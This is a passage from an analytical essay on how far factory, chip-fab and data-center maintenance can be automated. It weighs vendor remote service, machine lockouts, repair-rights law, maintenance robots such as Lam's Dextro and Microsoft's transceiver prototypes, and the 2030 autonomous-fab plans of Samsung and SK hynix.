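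Restoring the link took weeks. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines after disruption* reports that 618 of 1,295 wind farms were still cut off on March 22, nearly four weeks after the attack, although service teams were working around the clock. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption to satellite communication* reports that more than 95% of turbines were back online on April 19. The attack had disabled modems on the ground, so much of the work probably required sending people to the turbines.

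The incident suggests that a well-designed factory machine can keep producing without its service center, at least until something breaks. It also suggests that a vendor can serve many customers with few specialists only because the customers' machines usually fail at different times. When one event affects thousands of machines, all the customers need the same specialists at once.

An earthquake could have the same effect. Komori, a Japanese maker of printing presses, warns customers that damaged roads and traffic restrictions may delay its service engineers after a disaster. It also tells them not to switch the power back on until an engineer has checked the press and is present. A plant that followed this advice could be unable to print until an engineer arrived, even if its press was undamaged.

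Connected services also give customers another system to keep secure. In October 2026, Fanuc published a notice about the impact on its products and services of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites. An on-premises system avoids most of this exposure, but the customer loses the help of the vendor's specialists.

### Lockout and sanctions

Some vendors can prevent a machine from running. Yamazaki Mazak, whose Oguchi plant ran unattended in 1981, later fitted its machines with devices that detect when someone moves them. IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* reports that a moved machine won't operate until the user enters a passcode that only the company can issue and that changes with every move. Mazak does this to enforce export controls, because precise machine tools can be used to make weapons.

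Other Japanese machine tools have similar locks. According to a warning notice reproduced in the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), the system can block operation after strong vibration as well as after a move. The association tells owners to consult the supplier before moving a machine because of a merger, a bankruptcy or a natural disaster. An honest owner may therefore need the vendor's permission to restart production at a time when the vendor is hard to reach.

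Russia is the largest recent case of vendors withdrawing altogether. Before 2022 it imported 70% to 90% of its computer-controlled machine tools, according to StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025). Western and Japanese makers then left the market. In 2022 the arms maker Kalashnikov reported trouble with the supply, maintenance and servicing of its equipment, and said it would make more machine tools itself.

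Russian factories kept producing after Siemens and Fanuc left the country. Steblivskyi and Liemienov report in *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* that machines with the two companies' controls remained common there in 2025 and 2026, partly because new ones arrived through China. Companies in the Almaz-Antey arms group were developing spare parts for Western machines and planning to replace their controls. One Russian customer said it chose Fanuc because more specialists were available and its staff were easier to train.

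Local skill also helped reopen DMG Mori's factory in Ulyanovsk. The German-Japanese machine-tool maker lost control of the plant to the Russian state in 2024. The plant restarted that summer and made its first computer-controlled machine by September, after most of its former staff had returned. They already knew the product, so the plant lost far less skill when the vendor left than it would have if it had relied on a remote service center.

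Both accounts come from analysts at StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank that wants tighter export controls and so has reason to stress Russia's dependence and the gaps in the sanctions. Neither account measures how much output Russian plants lost to poor maintenance. Newer machines may also be harder to keep running. DMG Mori (2024) says it is fitting more devices that disable a machine if it is moved without authorization, and that it checks customers both when it sells a machine and when it supplies service and parts.

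### Repair rights for industrial machines

Most repair-rights laws protect people who own phones, household appliances, cars or tractors. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers much more factory equipment. It gives the user of a connected product, including an industrial robot, a right to the data the product generates through use. The user can also have the data sent to somebody else, such as an independent repair company.

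This would only partly help a manufacturer in Toyota's position. The act covers raw and lightly processed data, and its preamble excludes insights that a company derives from them with proprietary algorithms. ABB's *Understanding Your Robot's Condition* describes software that converts data from motors and gearboxes into a health score from 0 to 10. A customer could probably demand the motor data, but not the method behind the score or the records of other customers' robots that show which patterns come before a failure.

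In the United States, copyright law generally forbids breaking the digital locks that protect software, with exceptions that the Library of Congress reviews every three years. In 2024 the Library allowed people to bypass locks to repair commercial food equipment in places such as restaurants, but rejected a wider exception for industrial equipment. A 2023 Colorado law requires makers of farm machinery to provide parts, software and manuals to owners and independent repairers, but it does not cover factory robots.

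Even a strong right to repair, which would let a plant's technicians see the data and buy the parts, would still leave the plant to employ and train people who could use them. A company with only a few robots might reasonably find it cheaper to depend on the vendor, or on an independent service company that looks after several brands.

### AI as the diagnostician

Vendors now use AI for some of the reasoning their specialists do. Beckhoff, a German maker of industrial controls, offers an AI agent that monitors process values and log files and works through faults with service staff. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations* describes how the agent forms a hypothesis, diagnoses the fault from the evidence and proposes a remedy with step-by-step instructions. At the 2026 Hannover trade fair, ABB planned to show a system that analyzes live equipment data and gives recommendations to operators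 and managers, according to Microsoft, which supplies the cloud service. In October 2026, Fanuc announced that it would link its factory data software to Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

A specialist in another city can't smell burning grease. An AI system working with a technician beside the machine could improve on conventional remote service by prompting the technician for a missing observation and revising its diagnosis straight away. In the 1990s, some Japanese machine-tool makers tried to overcome the specialist's distance from the machine by sending video over telephone lines.

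Good instructions might also let less experienced people do more of the repairs. In the 2004 comparison, vendors were already expected to maintain machines with the help of untrained workers on site. But the vendors' descriptions of their AI tools don't include figures for how often the diagnosis is right, or how often a technician following the instructions succeeds. A wrong diagnosis can be expensive if someone spends a shift replacing a healthy gearbox because of it.

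If AI diagnosis proves reliable, some of the expertise that moved to service centers could return to the plant as software. Fanuc's on-premises version of ZDT already diagnoses faults without an outside connection, so it would keep working during an outage like Enercon's. It lacks the judgment of Fanuc's service staff, but an AI model running on the factory's own computers might eventually supply that. The vendor would probably still control the model's updates, and the plant would still need a technician to change the gearbox.

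## Chip fabs: automated production, manual maintenance

A modern chip factory, or fab, runs production with almost no operators, but technicians still open, clean and rebuild its machines by hand. Wafers, the thin silicon discs that carry the chips, suit automation better than phones or cars do because they are rigid, all the same size, and can go through hundreds of steps without anyone touching them. Fabs also need to keep people away from the wafers because a speck of dust from a worker can ruin a chip.

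### How wafers move without operators

Fabs that use 300-millimeter-wide wafers move them in sealed boxes that usually hold 25. Hoists on ceiling rails carry the boxes between the machines, called tools, and a small robot at the front of each tool unloads the wafers one at a time. Software called a manufacturing execution system tracks every box, chooses its next tool and selects the recipe, the stored settings for gas, power, temperature and time.

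Golra says in *Why Automation, Not Wafer Size, Determines Semiconductor Fab Cycle Time* that software, automatic transport and standard communication between tools and the fab's computers affect a fab's speed more than wafer size does. The communication standards, known as GEM300, let a fab connect tools from many makers to one system. Some older fabs have ceilings too low for the hoists that carry boxes of wafers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, a manager at the robot maker Kuka suggests that mobile robots could carry the boxes there instead.

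People still maintain the tools, supply parts and look after the facilities, as the Korean newspaper ETNews reports in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026). Fabs also employ process engineers, who develop and adjust the recipes, and quality and reliability engineers. *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023) treats all these jobs as candidates for further automation. It also finds that packaging and testing, the later stages of chipmaking, make less use of smart manufacturing.

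The robots also create work for technicians. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) recounts that a manager at Texas Instruments, which was building an $11 billion fab in Lehi, Utah, asked the dean of a nearby technical university for 800 trained technicians within a year to program the fab's robots. The dean replied that the university could not train that many so quickly. The story is second-hand, and 800 seems a lot for programming alone, so the manager may have meant technicians in general.

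Much of the remaining work is urgent. At a March 2026 workshop in California held by SEMI, the chip industry's main trade association, speakers said that fab managers spend 40% to 70% of their time on unexpected equipment failures and that unplanned downtime can cost up to $1 million an hour. At that cost, a fab can't leave a fault until morning the way Yamazaki did at Oguchi.

### One maintenance job on an etch chamber

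Preventive maintenance is frequent because the tools run continuously. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency*, an executive named Pannese describes a robot that moves wafers inside a vacuum chamber. It is rated for 11 million cycles and makes 86,000 moves a day, or about one a second, so it would reach its limit in 128 days. Fabs therefore service it every 90 days, giving up about 30% of its rated life to avoid an unexpected failure.

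Predictive maintenance, which replaces a part when sensor data show wear, could recover some of that life. But Semiconductor Engineering's *Getting Smarter About Tool Maintenance* explains that fabs use it only on selected tools because each predictive model takes money and engineering time.

Etching uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to remove material from a wafer, while deposition adds a thin layer. Both processes leave a film on the chamber walls and wear away the parts around the wafer. If the film grows too thick, it flakes onto the wafers. After a set number of wafers or hours of plasma, technicians take the tool out of production and open it.

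Technicians first have to vent the chamber. They shut off the process gases and the power, let the parts cool, flush the chamber several times with nitrogen to remove toxic or corrosive gas, and then bring it up to room pressure. Software can run most of this sequence, because it consists of operating valves and pumps and waiting. Making sure the chamber is safe is harder, because the film on the walls can react with moisture in the air and give off acid vapor.

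Opening the chamber is harder for a robot. The lid is heavy, and cables, cooling hoses and gas lines may be in the way. Tool designers arranged them for a person, who can reach around a bracket and feel whether a connector has come loose. The layout also varies between makers and between models from the same maker, so a robot that can open one chamber may be unable to reach the bolts on another.

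The technicians then replace the worn parts, including the ring that surrounds the wafer during etching. Many of these parts are brittle silicon, quartz or ceramic and fit with very little clearance. If the ring sits slightly too high or off center, the plasma etches the edge of the wafer differently from the middle. New parts arrive in sealed plastic bags, which are as awkward for a robot to handle as Tesla's mats were, and someone has to open them without getting dust on the parts.

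Cleaning requires judgment. Technicians wipe the walls with lint-free cloths and solvent until the film is gone, without scratching the protective coating underneath. They have to tell a stain from a deposit, often in a corner they can barely see. The film does not form in exactly the same places every time, so a robot cannot rely on repeating the same wiping path.

To reseal the chamber, they fit flexible rubber rings into grooves, close the lid and tighten the bolts evenly. A hair or a small nick on a ring can let in air. To find out, they pump the chamber down, close the valve to the pump and watch the pressure rise:

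leak rate = chamber volume × rise in pressure ÷ time

If the pressure in a 50-liter chamber rises by one millitorr a minute, roughly a millionth of atmospheric pressure, that is equivalent to adding 0.07 cubic centimeters of ordinary air a minute. A computer can easily measure that rise, but water evaporating from freshly wiped walls also raises the pressure, and only a real leak continues at a steady rate. If there is a leak, somebody has to find it, usually by spraying helium around the seals while a detector samples the gas inside.

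Requalification, the last stage, is the easiest to automate because it uses wafers. The tool runs test wafers to restore a thin, stable film on the walls, and other equipment then counts particles and measures how fast and evenly the chamber etches. A failed test is harder to automate because too many particles could come from a dirty part, a poorly wiped wall or a damaged seal, and the technicians may have to open the chamber and start again. A robot that got each of these six stages right 95% of the time would get the whole job right only 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

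A particle-physics laboratory has used robots for a comparable task. *First Cobotic-Assisted String Assembly of PIP-II SSR2 Cavities at Fermilab* (2026) describes collaborative robot arms helping to assemble accelerator parts whose inner surfaces must stay extremely clean. Operators stay as far away as possible while the sealing flange is off, exposing the inside. The team went from unpacking its first robot to a complete cleanroom setup in four months, but needed a special cart, new procedures and new safety rules. The arm meets the required cleanliness class only at 40% of its full speed or less. Robots can therefore open a clean vacuum system, at least with people in charge and in a setup built for one kind of part.

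### Maintenance robots already in fabs

Lam Research, an American maker of etch and deposition tools, introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro in December 2024. Dextro is a robotic arm on a mobile unit, with different attachments as hands, that installs parts and does other error-prone jobs with sub-micron precision, according to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*. A technician or engineer operates it. *Lam Research's Dextro robot brings 2x precision to semiconductor maintenance* (Ali, 2024) reports that Dextro worked only with Lam's Flex G and Flex H series of etch tools at launch, and that the company planned to add more in 2025.

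The main result available for Dextro is the doubled precision in Ali's title. Precision matters because a badly seated part can cause a failed test and force technicians to open the chamber again. In The Robot Report, Samsung vice president Young Ju Kim credits Dextro with error-free maintenance and better yield (the share of chips that work) but gives no figures. There seem to be no published data on how many technician hours Dextro saves, and it may save few, since a technician has to be there to run it.

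GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to inspect equipment at its Vermont plant for more than four years. Spot walks among pumps, motors and compressed-gas equipment, reading gauges and measuring temperatures. In Singapore, two Spots have patrolled the sub-fab, the floor of support equipment beneath the cleanroom, since April 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (*자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입*, 2026). By mid-November they had walked about 900 kilometers and made more than 90,000 inspections, with a mission success rate of 99%.

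That is roughly 400 inspections a day, or one for every ten meters walked. The success rate presumably means that the robots completed their rounds, and the report doesn't give how many faults they found or missed. Spot cannot fix the faults it finds. GlobalFoundries plans to begin testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, in early 2027 to learn which manual jobs it could do in a fab. Boston Dynamics describes GlobalFoundries as the first chipmaker to test a humanoid, so humanoids are at an earlier stage in fabs than in Chinese car plants.

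### SEMI's white paper on maintenance automation

In April 2026, SEMI published a white paper on what it would take to automate preventive maintenance. Its Korean Autonomous Fab Working Group wrote the paper, according to SEMI's *Smart Manufacturing*. In an autonomous fab, software and robots run production and maintain the equipment.

The paper draws on a survey of 79 industry representatives, including people from Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, conducted between July 6 and August 31, 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* reports that they expected maintenance automation to take 8.23 years on average, and that about half of them said ten years, which means the rest averaged about six and a half. Counted from the end of the survey, 8.23 years would be late 2033, more than three years after Samsung and SK hynix's target date for their own automation plans.

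SEMI recruited respondents through an open invitation in *Charting the Path to Autonomous Fab* (Shim, 2025), which already called maintenance automation a cornerstone of the autonomous fab. People who believed in the idea, or sold products for it, were probably more likely to answer. Enthusiasts tend to expect early success, so an average of more than eight years is rather sobering. But the figure is only an average of guesses, and the popularity of ten years, a round number, suggests that many respondents had no detailed schedule in mind.

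*SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, a summary by Shim, also reports that companies designed more than 97% of their component logistics without robots in mind. It does not explain how SEMI measured this, but the figure may be a share of respondents, since 77 out of 79 is 97.5%. Either way, replacement parts come in packages that people have to open and identify, so even a robot that could fit a part perfectly would need a person to hand it the part.

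Shim lists eight areas in which the industry needs standards. The right-hand column gives an example of a problem that standards in each area could address.

| Area for standards | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Robot-ready equipment design | Bolts and cables that only a hand can reach |
| Universal robot interfaces | A different robot for every maker's tools |
| Shared data dictionaries and communication protocols | Tools that record the same reading under different names |
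| Logistics and packaging | Bags and labels meant for people |
| Modular equipment design | Taking apart a whole assembly to reach one part |
| Cleanliness and safety | Robots that shed particles or move close to people |
| Links between predictive and preventive maintenance | A warning of wear that does not start a maintenance job |
| Validation with digital twins | Testing a robot on a tool that should be producing |

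The working group began with the easier items on this list. Shim's *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group* describes early discussions of robots that carry parts and standard packaging, with collaborative robots and fully automatic maintenance to follow. Delivering a sealed box to the right tool is much like moving wafers, which fabs already do well.

### Is the obstacle really interoperability?

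SEMI maintains that the remaining challenge is getting equipment, robots, data and logistics to work together (interoperability), and that technology is no longer the obstacle. Youbean Kim of Myongji University, a former Samsung engineer, made the same argument in a keynote on SEMICON Korea's white paper, *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*. In the survey, 69 of 79 respondents (87.3%) named equipment not designed for automation as a major obstacle.

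The history of wafer transport gives the argument some support. Fabs could automate transport because toolmakers agreed on standard boxes, loading positions and messages, but maintenance has no comparable standards. Even charging is unsettled, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are reportedly working together on charging standards for mobile robots in fabs (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2026) records that a committee in Japan approved work on a communication guide for maintenance robots only in June 2026, with final approval planned for December 15. The guide will describe the concept and suggest specifications to be developed later, so robot makers will still lack a detailed standard to build to.

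Dextro is a good test of the claim because Lam makes both the robot and the tools it services. Lam had its own drawings and data, could design the attachments to fit, and did not need a competitor's cooperation. If interoperability were the only thing missing, Dextro should have been able to maintain those tools alone. Instead, Lam launched a robot that a technician operates and that does selected tasks on two series of tools. Lam may have kept the technician for safety or cost, but more likely a robot could not yet do the whole job reliably.

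The survey's most common complaint is also partly about technology. It is hard to redesign a chamber so that a robot can reach every bolt and the plasma still behaves the same way, and agreeing on a standard does not solve that problem. Fanuc was still redesigning its cabinet plant after 22 years. Fab tools can stay in use for many years, so a new standard would do little for equipment already in place.

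SEMI writes the industry's standards, so it tends to see a shortage of standards as the problem. Its argument is strongest for parts delivery, data formats and robot charging, where working technology exists but companies have made different choices. It is much weaker for cleaning, seals and failed tests. Standards would still help indirectly there, because a robot maker that could sell one design to every fab would have more money to spend on solving these problems.

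### Samsung's and SK hynix's plans for 2030

Headlines about chip fabs without people by 2030 go well beyond what the companies have said. Samsung (2026) promised to turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, with AI agents for quality, production, logistics and repair, plus humanoid and specialized robots. It did not promise factories without workers or mention chip fabs specifically. It also planned to use AI to improve workplace safety, which suggests that it expects people to keep working in its factories.

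The stronger claim comes from the press. Shilov's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* attributes it to the news site DigiTimes, which cited ETNews. The article also reports that Samsung was investing "tens of millions of won" in projects such as smart sensors. That is less than $70,000, so some zeros were probably dropped as the story was re-reported.

| Plan or result | Basis | Stage reached by late 2026 |
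|---|---|---|
| Samsung: "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030 | Company statement | Robots arriving gradually |
| Samsung: chip fabs without people by 2030 | Press reports | Sensors and data systems in development or use |
| Samsung: robots for manual work in fabs from 2028 | Press reports | Team formed, choosing partners |
| SK hynix: an autonomous fab by 2030 | Company executive | No site announced |
| SK hynix: time for equipment maintenance and defect analysis cut by more than 50% | Company executive | Reported as achieved |
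| SK hynix: about 30% less parts inventory | Company executive | Expected |

Samsung's chip division now has a robotics team led by a vice president, Lee Seok-won. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects the team to start with preventive maintenance. According to ETNews, the team will choose outside robot companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028. That leaves at most three years to reach a fab without maintenance staff by the end of 2030. Wafer transport relied on agreed standards, but maintenance robots may reach the fabs before standards for them are ready.

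Kim (2026), in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*, reports on a separate Samsung project, the company's first humanoid, which it will show in January. The head of Samsung's phone and appliance division leads the office developing it. A motor connected directly to each finger joint lets the robot turn objects and adjust its grip, which would be useful for fitting chamber parts. Samsung plans to use the robot in its own factories before selling it for homes, but Kim doesn't mention chip fabs.

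SK hynix, the other large Korean memory-chip maker, announced its plan for an autonomous fab at a conference held by Nvidia in March 2026. In Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026), vice president Do Seungyong describes three parts: software that helps make decisions, robots and transport systems, and a digital twin of the fab for testing changes. In the trade press, Hornbeck (2026) is similarly cautious about the goal in *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030*, describing systems that control the cleanroom with "minimal human intervention" rather than none.

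Do credits the decision-making software with the 50% saving in maintenance and defect analysis, so the saving probably applies to working out what is wrong and what to do about it. Technicians are unlikely to be opening and cleaning a chamber in half the time. If diagnosis takes up a fifth of maintenance and repair downtime, as in the Augsburg study, halving diagnosis time would reduce that downtime by about a tenth.

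### The equipment makers' engineers

A chipmaker could remove its own maintenance staff and still have many technicians in its fab, because toolmakers keep field engineers at or near their customers' fabs. These engineers install new tools, handle difficult repairs and often do routine maintenance under contract.

Support staff on permanent standby currently go in when a tool develops a problem, but Samsung wants to need them less. In October 2026, Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 반도체 협력사에 “AI로 장비 고장·오류 사전 대응” 주문...장비업계 기술 전략 바뀌나* that the company had asked its main suppliers to build AI into their tools so that people would have less to repair and adjust. The suppliers include the world's five largest: Applied Materials, ASML, Lam, Tokyo Electron and KLA.

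Saleem reports in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage* that Samsung has also begun sharing live production data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers. Chipmakers have been reluctant to share such data because it can reveal valuable recipes, so this is a change. Vendors can use the data to diagnose some faults without visiting, but a person still has to open the chamber if the fault is inside it.

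Saleem presents the platform as a way to weaken Samsung's union, which won large bonuses in 2026 after threatening to strike. Samsung may well want to depend less on its own workers, but doing so would make it depend more on its suppliers, and a strike or trade dispute affecting one of them could be just as disruptive.

### What AI decides, and who designs the next fab

AI already makes or supports several engineering decisions in production, including routing, which is choosing the tool each box of wafers visits next. Simple rules, such as serving the oldest box first, work badly when some wafers must reach the next step within a few hours, before their surface deteriorates. Speakers at SEMI's March workshop described software that learns better routes by trial and error, usually in simulation, while balancing yield, waiting time and the use of each tool.

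AI also sorts images of defects and helps find their causes. Workshop participants heard that this had shortened the search for a root cause from days to hours and recovered 0.3% of the chips on a wafer, which is worth a lot in a large fab. According to Shilov, Samsung's sensing system controls the evenness of the plasma automatically, so it can correct drift before many wafers are affected.

A speaker at the workshop also warned that purely statistical AI is unreliable at finding causes. Suppose defects rise in the same week that technicians replace a ring in one chamber and the fab changes its supplier of a gas. The data alone may fit both explanations equally well. An engineer would test them, for example by running wafers through another chamber with the new gas. The speaker recommended models that represent cause and effect, but somebody still has to build that knowledge into the models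 or let them run such experiments on expensive wafers.

These decisions keep an existing process within its limits. Creating a process for a new generation of chips means choosing the materials, the order of hundreds of steps and the recipe for each step, often for structures that no fab has made before. Do says SK hynix's software draws on its engineers' judgment. That should work well for faults the engineers have seen, but a new process has no history of faults at first.

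Do expects the autonomous fab to shorten the time between designing a chip and mass-producing it, and SK hynix uses its digital twin to check layouts and production flows before building them. AI could therefore do a good deal of the planning for the next fab. But chipmakers buy most of their tools, so even if a fab could replace every ring and seal by itself, companies such as ASML and Lam would still have to design and build the machines for its successor.

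## Data centers: repair by robots, or no repair at all

A data center already works much like a lights-out factory. Its servers run day and night unattended, and because they produce computation, nobody has to load raw material or carry away finished goods. People are there mainly to repair equipment and install new hardware. An operator who wants to do without them can have robots make the repairs or let equipment "fail in place", which means leaving broken units where they are and relying on spare capacity until the operator replaces the whole system.

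### What software can fix

Training a large AI model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Normally none can start the next step until all have finished the last, so one failed GPU halts the rest, just as one stopped station halts an assembly line. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta restarts such a job. A diagnostic tool finds the server that the others are waiting for, and the job resumes from its last saved state with a GPU from a small reserve. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

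Restarting a training run on 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, so a ten-minute restart each time would leave eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. Meta's newer method divides the GPUs into groups that each train on different data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts and the others keep training, much as factory machines working in parallel keep running when one breaks down. This raises the productive share to 80%.

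Software can sometimes act before a fault interrupts work. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors temperature, power and error counts in a GPU cluster at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. For the faults it caught, the median warning came 17 to 36 hours ahead, depending on the type of fault, which is long enough to move the work elsewhere. It caught 80% of overheating cases but only a third of uncorrectable memory errors, and about a third of the warnings of each type were false alarms.

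These methods move work away from broken hardware, but the hardware stays broken.

| Fault | What software can do | What still needs hands |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug or crashed operating system | Reboot the server or install a correction | Usually nothing |
| Failed GPU or GPU memory | Restart the job on a spare | Replacing the GPU or the server |
| Dirty or loose optical link | Send data another way, if there is one | Reseating, cleaning or replacing the parts |
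| Broken cable or switch | Send data another way, if there is one | Laying a new cable or replacing the switch |
| Failed power supply or cooling pump | Move the work and shut down safely | Replacing the part |

Software has the least time to respond to cooling faults. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) calculates that a 25-kilogram computing module drawing 5 kilowatts warms by about 0.4 °C a second once it loses its coolant. It would use up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute, so a protective circuit has to cut the power before software can move the work elsewhere.

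In ByteDance's maintenance tickets, software accounted for 46% of faults, hardware for 41%, and the building or its environment for the other 13%. The last two groups, 54% of the tickets, could have needed a person at the equipment, though some hardware faults clear after a reset.

People still investigate the faults that automatic diagnosis handles worst. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions at Meta to seven servers that produced wrong numbers without reporting any error. Each investigation took between several hours and several days.

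### Repairs per day for 100,000 accelerators

There seems to be no public count of the parts technicians replace in a cluster of this size, but the rate of interruptions gives a rough idea. On about 32,000 GPUs, Meta had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, with the usual eight in each, would have about 29 interruptions a day. The forecast of one failure every 18 minutes implies 80 a day, nearly three times as many. Part of the gap may come from the network, since a cluster that large has to span several buildings.

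For comparison, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, where many failures needed repair by the vendor.

| Source | Observed or forecast rate | Equivalent for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 29 interruptions a day |
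| *From Detection to Recovery*, 504 GPUs | 17 failures in 55 days | 61 failures a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues, forecast | One failure every 18 minutes | 80 failures a day |
| *ReviveMoE*, IBM clusters | 2–5% hardware failures a month | 8–21 servers a day, if the percentages refer to servers |

Not every interruption leads to a repair. Meta attributes 78% of its interruptions to hardware. A specific component, such as GPU memory, a drive, a switch or a cable, caused 406 of 678 interruptions, or 60%. If each of these needed one repair, 100,000 GPUs would need 17 to 48 repairs a day.

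That range may be too high, because new firmware or a restart can fix some component faults, and one bad server can interrupt a job several times. It may also be too low, because a part with a working backup can fail without interrupting anything and still need replacing. Meta's interruption rate per GPU has apparently fallen by about 40% since it trained Llama 3, when it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs.

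Failure rates are hardest to estimate for network links. *MCCL* (2026) repeats a common illustration in which each link between a server and its switch lasts five years on average, so 100,000 links would have about 55 failures a day. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Alibaba measured a far lower rate, with 0.057% of such links failing each month, or about two a day for 100,000 links. Links that work intermittently may explain some of the difference, if Alibaba did not count them as failed.

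If each repair takes a technician two hours, 17 to 48 repairs a day would require 34 to 96 hours of labor, which 4 to 12 people could handle on eight-hour shifts. Cutting such a small crew would save little in wages, so an operator of expensive GPUs has more to gain from faster repairs.

### Microsoft's plan for data centers that repair themselves

Most physical repairs in cloud data centers take days, and even urgent ones take hours, according to Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*. The software that detects a fault issues a ticket, and a technician then has to find and repair the equipment. Hong and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, propose cutting the wait to minutes by having the same software control robots directly. They adapt the levels used for self-driving cars to describe how far a data center has automated its repairs.

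| Level | What the machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No repair work | All repairs |
| 1 | Assist a technician | Operate the devices |
| 2 | Carry out specialized tasks, alone or by remote control | Supervise or control them |
| 3 | Complete whole tasks from start to finish | Supervise to a limited extent |
| 4 | Carry out every repair | Oversee the site, without having to enter the halls |

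The team started with the network, where faults are common. A spare link for every GPU would cost too much and use too much energy, so one bad link can put expensive hardware out of use. Many links run through optical transceivers, small plug-in units that convert electrical signals into light.

Technicians repair a faulty network link in stages. They first reseat the transceiver, which means pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This often works, because it restarts the unit and improves the electrical contact. If the fault returns, they clean the transceiver and the end of the optical fiber, where a speck of dirt can make the connection come and go. Next they replace the transceiver and then the cable, and as a last resort they replace the network card or the switch.

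Microsoft's two prototypes handled the first two stages. One was an arm with a slim gripper that slid between cables and pulled a transceiver by its tab without pressing on the fiber. The other separated the fiber from the transceiver, inspected and cleaned both, and reconnected them within a few minutes. It could inspect a cable end with eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. If it could not get a part clean, it signaled for human help. The team was not yet working on laying new fibers.

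Robots could also cause less damage than technicians, who sometimes create faults in neighboring links when they move cables to reach a part. A robot can report which cables it is about to touch so that software can reroute their traffic first. Robots could also do preventive maintenance in quiet periods, such as reseating every transceiver on a switch where several have already failed. Data centers now do little of this because it takes technicians' time and risks new errors.

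Hong and colleagues expect Levels 3 and 4 to be easier to reach once Level 2 works. That seems optimistic, because the last step includes all the rare repairs that nobody has designed a robot for. Even transceivers come in dozens of designs that differ in shape, material and stiffness where a hand or robot grips them. Hong and colleagues want manufacturers to reduce that variety, and SEMI has asked for similar changes to chipmaking tools for the same reason.

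Microsoft has since reported progress on harder tasks. *CRAFT*, the web page of its robotics team, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch from Nvidia's GB200 AI system. In another experiment, one arm parted tangled cables with a tool modeled on chopsticks while a second arm plugged in a transceiver. Microsoft describes the connector robot's success rate as high but gives no number, and both results appear to be demonstrations rather than repairs in a working data center. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* sets a much wider goal of having robots handle hardware from a rack's first assembly until its removal.

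Elsewhere, people still do most cable work. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) reports that people are still commonly needed to install, route and replace data-center cables. The work is hard to automate because a robot has to push in a plug by feel without disturbing the ones packed around it. Car plants have similar difficulty automating work on wiring harnesses.

### Meta's trials

Meta has tested robots in working data centers. WIRED reported on the trials in August 2026, drawing on interviews with current and former Meta workers, and TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes WIRED's report.

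| Robot | Task | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Two two-armed robots from Watney Robotics | Swapping network cables | Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025 |
| ABB machines | Reseating components | Prometheus data center, New Albany, Ohio |
| Kinova Gen3 arm | Switching servers off and on | Not stated |
| Rack movers and inventory robots | Moving heavy racks and tracking equipment | Several sites, in regular use |

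The Watney robots work under supervision and are slower than technicians, which puts them at about Level 2 on Microsoft's scale. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines an AI data center most needs to keep running.

The simpler robots need help too. Inventory robots can have trouble at corners and around cables, and workers have to move some of them between buildings. According to tbreak, a technology site, Meta is also testing the inventory robot for inspecting failed equipment. But its grayscale camera cannot tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people still have to do some of the checks. A color camera would easily fix this, but getting a robot to handle dense cables is much harder.

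A Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. TechRadar overstated this in the headline of *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, which refers to up to 80% of "human workload". The worker's estimate covers only certain jobs and depends on a system that does not yet work well enough. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field has had many pilots but "no provable working solution."

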